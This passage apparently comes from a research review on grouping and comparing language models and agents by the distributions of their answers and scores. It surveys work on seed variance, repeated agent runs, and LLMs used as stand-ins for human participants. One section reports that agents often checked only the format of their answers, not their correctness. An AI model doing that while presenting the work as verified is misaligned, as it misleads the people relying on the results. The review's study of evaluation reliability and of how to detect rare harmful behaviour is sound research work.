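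Qiao and colleagues grouped the models with hierarchical clustering, which starts with each model on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 72B were separate from all the others, and several of the remaining groups mixed models from different companies. Newer models tended to be closer than older ones to models from other families. The pattern held with all four embedding models, but it doesn't show why models are becoming more alike.

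The study collected one answer per prompt, so it can't separate differences between models from variation between runs. Two independent sets of answers from the same model would also have a positive average distance, and a model with highly variable answers would tend to look far from every other model. Collecting a second set of answers from each model would show how much of the distance is noise. Qiao and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance between two models' full distributions of answers in a theoretical bound, but estimating that distance would require repeated runs.

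Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, avoid sampling altogether. They take a fixed set of $N$ prompts with ready-made responses and calculate the logarithm of the probability that each model gives to each response. Subtracting a model's average from its own values gives a list $\xi$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between models $i$ and $j$, averaged over the prompts, is then approximately

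$$\text{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)\approx\frac{1}{2N}\|\xi_i-\xi_j\|^2$$

For example, suppose one model has log-probabilities of −10, −12 and −8, and another has −11, −12 and −10. The centred lists are (0, −2, 2) and (0, −1, 1). The squared distance between them is 2, so the estimated divergence is 2/6, or about 0.33.

Oyama and colleagues mapped 552 models in this way. For eight of them, they also used sampled answers to estimate the divergence. The two estimates ranked the pairs similarly, with a correlation of 0.94 for these eight models and 0.83 for a set of 24. The approximation assumes that the models are close to the process that produced the fixed responses, so it may be poor for unusual models. The lists also predicted benchmark scores for models left out of the fitting, and the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.83 to 0.91 on four benchmarks and 0.59 on the fifth.

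The log-probability map can also show how a prompt changes a model's behaviour. Oyama and colleagues tried adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts, repeating the prompts twice, and doing both. Doing both changed a model's list by roughly the sum of the separate changes, with a median relative error of 6%. An evaluator could use this to predict the effects of some combinations of prompt changes without testing each one.

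The two kinds of map suit different questions. Embedding distances reflect meaning as far as the embedding model captures it. They need only the text of the answers, so they work for closed models. Log-probabilities have no sampling noise and don't depend on an embedding model, but they treat two wordings of the same answer as different outcomes, and Oyama and colleagues could use only models with public weights. Because the responses are fixed in advance, a model could have a rare and dangerous habit that never affects its list of log-probabilities.

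Neither study uses barycenters to form groups. Oyama and colleagues' lists are points in Euclidean space, so an evaluator could cluster them with ordinary k-means.

Neither map shows what the answers in a group have in common, so someone still has to read them. Reif and colleagues compared a plain list of answers with their own graph, which merges shared words and phrases. Participants were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets of answers was more diverse. They were more accurate with the list on detailed questions, by about 6 points for questions about one set and 10 points for those about how two sets differed. An evaluator could use a graph to see how varied a group's answers are, but should read the answers themselves before describing what distinguishes the group.

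## What repeated testing of AI systems has shown

The closest known experiment to Wasserstein k-means on AI evaluation scores, from February 2026, grouped score distributions by W1 but used a different kind of centre. The other studies below repeated their tests and found splits or wide variation, but did not cluster the score distributions. They are evidence that the distributions contain structure, but they don't show whether Wasserstein k-means would find it.

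### The closest application

When a system answers a question several times and then picks one answer, its accuracy depends only on that answer. Watanabe and Sun (2026), in *Empirical Cumulative Distribution Function Clustering for LLM-based Agent System Analysis*, looked at all the answers instead. They asked GPT-4o mini questions from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension test, and collected ten answers to each question under each setting. One experiment used 50 personas, such as an occupation, placed at the start of the prompt, and the other used 50 temperatures from 0 to just under 2. Each answer's score was the similarity between its embedding and that of the nearest correct answer, so a wrong answer could still receive partial credit. This gave a distribution of ten scores for every combination of question and setting.

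Watanabe and Sun calculated W1 between every pair of distributions and sorted the distributions into 16 groups with k-medoids. This algorithm resembles k-means, but each group's centre is one of its own members, so it contains only scores that real answers received. A barycenter does not guarantee this. The algorithm picks starting centres one at a time, then swaps centres for other members as long as a swap lowers the total distance.

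Before clustering, distributions with the same accuracy varied widely, especially when accuracy was low. Even where accuracy was perfect, some individual answers were wrong. The clusters were more uniform and depended much more on the subject of the question than on the persona. Questions about the Normans and Super Bowl 50 were relatively easy, while answers about chloroplasts were often far from correct. Temperature also made little difference overall, although the groups that formed at low temperatures broke up at high ones.

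Accuracy left out a lot, but the experiment doesn't show that mean similarity would have too. Accuracy was a crude measure here because, with three questions per subject, it could take only four values. Watanabe and Sun did not try clustering on mean similarity. They ranked their 16 groups by the area under each centre's cumulative curve, which gives the same order as ranking the centres by their means.

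The worst group may also result more from the prompt than from the model, because the prompt asked for one-word answers and the example from that group needed a longer one. Ten answers is also a small sample, since two ten-run samples of the Split profile are about 0.18 apart in W1 on average.

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compares 80 models and model versions by the probabilities they gave to possible continuations of a sequence. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence described earlier. The distances passed a basic check, since compressed copies of the same model were 0.20 apart on average and different models were 0.51 apart. The paper also groups models by how often their answers disagreed and tests whether those groups are useful. Votes among four models from different groups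 scored 0.76, compared with 0.60 for four models from one group. Watanabe and Sun's clusters have had no comparable outside test.

### Training the same model again

The clearest two-peaked score distributions come from training a model many times rather than repeatedly running a finished one. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small language models to add numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. They trained the models on examples with up to 35 digits and tested them on examples with 40. Every model of the smallest size failed the test, but at many larger sizes the models split into a low-accuracy group and a high-accuracy group.

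Across the 200 seeds, the share of models that learned to add longer numbers mostly rose gradually with size above a minimum, and so did the average accuracy of those models. Someone who trains only one model of each size might instead see accuracy leap at some point and conclude that the ability requires a model of that size. On a second task, counting, average accuracy across all models fell over part of the range of sizes because a smaller share of them succeeded, even though the average among successful models kept rising.

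The scoring could have caused the split, since a sum with one wrong digit counted as entirely wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried a continuous measure based on loss, which is high when the model gives the correct digit a low probability. They took the highest loss on any digit of each answer, averaged these values over the test, and found that the models still formed two groups.

They also calculated the W2 distance from each size's score distribution to the largest size's. This distance dropped sharply at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, when highly successful models first appeared. The most common score jumped only at a larger size. W2 was convenient for tracking this change, but a simpler plot would probably have worked. If every model scored exactly 0 or 1, squared W2 would equal the difference between the two sizes' success rates.

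Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it by resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values. They then trained the model further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy of the 80 models on MMLU |
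|---|---|
| 5% | most near 0% |
| 10% | one group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | all around 25% or above |

Random guessing scores 25% on these questions, so the two groups in the middle row differ mainly in whether the models learned to give a valid answer, not in how much they know. If the groups were equal in size and scored 0% and 26%, the mean would be 13%, which is far from both scores.

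Scoring invalid answers as zero might again have created the gap, but the loss on the correct answers also had two peaks, and the dip test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). Some groups showed up in the loss but not in accuracy, for example among the models trained on the 5% mixture. The loss on the training text had only one smooth peak across the 80 seeds.

In a third experiment, the peaks corresponded to known behaviours. The researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions, for example changing "My unicorn does move" to "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit two rules, one based on grammatical structure and the other on word order. On the test sentences, a model that follows the grammatical rule, which is the correct one, scores 100%, and a model that follows the word-order rule scores 0%. Most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The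 three-layer models had a single peak at about 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently. The researchers could link peaks to behaviours because each rule led to a different score, which is true of few benchmarks.

In all these experiments, a histogram was enough to show the split, and there were few enough model sizes and mixtures to look at every histogram. Clustering could help a researcher with hundreds of combinations of model size, data and task sort them into those that fail, those that split and those that reliably succeed. Once the researcher knew about the split, the share of seeds above a threshold would sort them nearly as well.

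Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps. They examined ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. The larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from seed to seed. In a given model, the probability of the correct answer rose abruptly between one saved copy and the next. So at a single point in training, some seeds may have made the jump while others have not, which would produce two peaks in the score distribution.

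The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from just after the jump into the copy of the model saved just before it, and recovered most of the improvement. Clustering the scores could have identified which seeds to compare, but it could not have identified this cause. Ten seeds per size are too few to describe the shape of a distribution.

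### Repeating an agent's runs

Results vary widely across repeated runs of finished agents, but none of the studies here demonstrates two peaks in the distribution of one configuration's graded scores on one task. The largest collection of runs, from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), has only pass/fail results. It covers 12 configurations, each run ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or 60,000 runs in all. In each task, the agent has to fix a reported problem in real software, and automated tests determine whether it succeeded.

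Each configuration's success rate over the whole benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst repeats. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. For 11 of the 12 configurations, the ten success rates passed a test for a normal distribution. This is weak evidence that the agents had only one way of behaving, because ten values are few for such a test and an average over 500 tasks tends to look normal whatever happens on the individual tasks.

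Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tested coding assistants in conversation with a simulated user. They used 16 scenarios, each with a relaxed and a mildly rude version of the user, for a total of 32 test cases. They ran one configuration, built on the model GLM-5.1, five times. Its overall quality index varied little between runs, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94, but 16 of the 32 cases passed the automated checks in some runs and failed them in others.

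The table shows how often three of these agents passed the same task in sets of five runs. The last column gives the share of tasks each agent would have passed every time if all tasks had the same pass rate.

| Agent | Average pass rate | Tasks never passed | Tasks sometimes passed | Tasks always passed | Always passed if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench | 34.4% | 47.1% | 37.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
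| Devstral 2, SWE-bench | 63.5% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| GLM-5.1, AgentLens | 72.5% | 3.1% | 50.0% | 46.9% | 20.0% |

The average score doesn't show how few tasks a user can depend on the system to solve. DeepSWE-preview solved about a third of the tasks on a typical attempt, but fewer than half that many on all five attempts. Many tasks were solved either every time or never, mostly because the tasks differ in difficulty.

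With ten runs per task, the probabilities of passing $k$ times in a row, for $k = 1$ to $10$, determine exactly what share of tasks the agent passed zero times, once, twice and so on. A clustering of observed task pass rates would use only these shares. Clustering could still help sort a large number of agents, but 12 configurations are easy to compare directly.

Comparing transcripts, Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. On one task, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The first put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded. The scores record only that one run passed and the other failed, not how their actions differed.

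The average in AgentLens is stable partly because the overall pass rate makes up only a sixth of the quality index. Judging from how often each case passed, the pass rate should vary by about 6 percentage points between repeats, which moves the index by about one point. Half of the cases are unstable, although Podivilov and colleagues describe them as a small set. Some of the 15 cases that passed every time may be unstable too, since a case with a pass rate of 80% passes five times in a row about a third of the time. Counting how often each case passes, as Podivilov and colleagues do, is enough to find most of the instability.

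Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, collected data closer to what distribution clustering needs, because their scores are graded. They gave agents four scientific tasks, each with a published specialist model that the agent could find and operate. They tested 432 configurations, which differed in the information provided, the use of reasoning, instructions to check the answer, the time limit and the underlying language model. Each configuration attempted each task five times.

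In 42% of the combinations of configuration and task, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. The figure ranged from 18% for a set of astronomy questions to 72% for predicting how RNA molecules fold. Scores also varied widely, and among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, 53.9% of the variance came from rerunning the same configuration. These results show that the agents were unreliable, but five runs are too few to tell whether any configuration's scores have two peaks.

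Averages that leave out unfinished runs can mislead in two ways. Wiedmann and colleagues gave unfinished runs no score, and on the RNA task only 61.7% of runs finished. The finished runs had a mean score of 0.628. Counting the others as 0 would lower the mean to 0.39 and put 38% of all runs in a peak at zero. With the small and medium-sized language models, more time raised the share of runs that finished but lowered their average score. This may be because agents taking a wrong approach had time to submit a poor answer.

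The scale can also make results look better than they are. On a task of estimating galaxies' redshifts from images, the agents closed an average of 75% of the gap between the language model alone and the specialist model. But the language model alone did so badly that the agents' mean score on the original scale was −0.109, slightly worse than predicting the average redshift for every galaxy. More than half of the finished runs failed to beat that simple prediction by the required margin. The runs may form two distinct groups, but checking this would require plotting the scores, since any cutoff divides runs into two.

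Clustering could help sort this study's 1,728 combinations of configuration and task, which are too many to inspect one by one. Noise makes this difficult, since two five-run samples of the Split profile typically differ by 0.50. Pooling configurations that received the same information would give 540 planned runs per task for each level of information, but would mix different configurations. Wiedmann and colleagues have released the transcripts and results, so other researchers could try both clustering and pooling.

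Wiedmann and colleagues clustered descriptions of behaviour instead of scores. A language model described each run, and an algorithm grouped descriptions with similar meanings. This revealed habits that the scores could not, such as checking only the format of answers, which the agents did in about three quarters of runs. The share of runs that checked answers against reference data rose only from 19% to 22% with stronger instructions to verify. Giving the agents a tool that scored their answers roughly tripled that share.

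Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, also found that agents with similar success rates can act differently. They compared 100 language models by the probabilities each gave to actions in a fixed set of recorded runs. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, some models remained similar even after the researchers controlled for success rate and model size. An evaluator who wants to know how agents behave may therefore learn more from the agents' actions than from their score distributions.

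Partial credit could make the shape of a score distribution more informative. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 long office tasks, each with a list of checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed only 3.8% of the tasks, so pass/fail scoring would give it zero on nearly all of them, but it earned 43.9% of the available credit.

Checkpoint scores might also form several peaks, because an agent can lose many points through one early mistake. In one task, an agent registered a customer under a person's name instead of the company's. Later checks looked for the company, so the agent lost 10 of the 33 points. If an agent made this mistake only in some runs, its scores could fall into two separate groups. Shi and colleagues gave four models three attempts at each task, and the best of three scored about 8 percentage points higher than a single attempt. Three attempts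 are enough to show that results vary, but too few to show the shape of their distribution.

### Comparing models with people

Researchers have also used the Wasserstein distance to test whether language models can stand in for people in experiments. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave 11 models the instructions from nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. They compared the models' decisions with those of people in a recent replication of the experiments.

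The models often reproduced the average effects. Qwen-72B, one of the best, replicated seven of the nine experiments. But the models' distributions often did not match people's. For LLaMA-70B, the difference in standard deviation accounted for more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance in four of the experiments. In one of these, people's orders varied widely, while those of four strong models were concentrated on a few values. In two other experiments, the main problem was the difference in means.

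Comparing averages did not show this lack of variety, but the standard deviation would have shown most of it. Clustering the models' decision distributions could show which models fail in the same way. Where differences in spread account for most of the distance between distributions, k-means on the mean and standard deviation would probably give similar groups.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the distance between sets of human data from different sites, to judge how large the other distances were. This comparison has the same purpose as Cummins's split halves, but it also includes real differences between groups of participants.

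Asking LLaMA-70B to explain its reasoning before deciding changed the mean of its decisions more than their spread. In one experiment, its average order rose from 9.2 to 10.0 units when the business paid for the stock itself, and from 7.9 to 9.5 when customers financed it. Both averages moved closer to the human ones, but the gap between the two conditions, the effect the experiment was designed to test, shrank from 1.3 units to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also scored the model's explanations for certain habits. Justifying the same decision round after round was the one most consistently associated with a poor match to human behavior.

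A mismatch in spread can be severe in surveys too. In an example from Czolgowski and Iyasele, 37% of people chose 10 on a ten-point scale and the rest were widely spread, while the model put 90% of its probability on 5. But the human spread reflects differences between people, whereas the spread in repeated answers to one prompt reflects only the model's randomness. A model could therefore describe a typical person well and still have far too little spread.

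The Wasserstein distance is unnecessary when the human result is a single number. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses it only for a game in which players choose a number from 11 to 20, where the published human result is a whole distribution. For single-number results, such as the average offer in a bargaining game, the benchmark tests whether the difference between models and people is within a preset margin.

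### Rare harmful behaviour

No public data from 2026 appear to include enough repeats of any single test of harmful behaviour to describe the tail of its score distribution. None of the agent studies above ran a configuration more than ten times per task. If all ten runs are harmless, the harm rate on that task could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The SWE-bench collection is large enough to contain rare events. Each configuration has 5,000 runs, so something that happens once in a thousand runs would occur five times on average. But those five runs would probably be on different tasks, and researchers could not identify them from the pass/fail score. They would have to search the transcripts for a specific harmful action, then run several hundred repeats of each task where it occurred.
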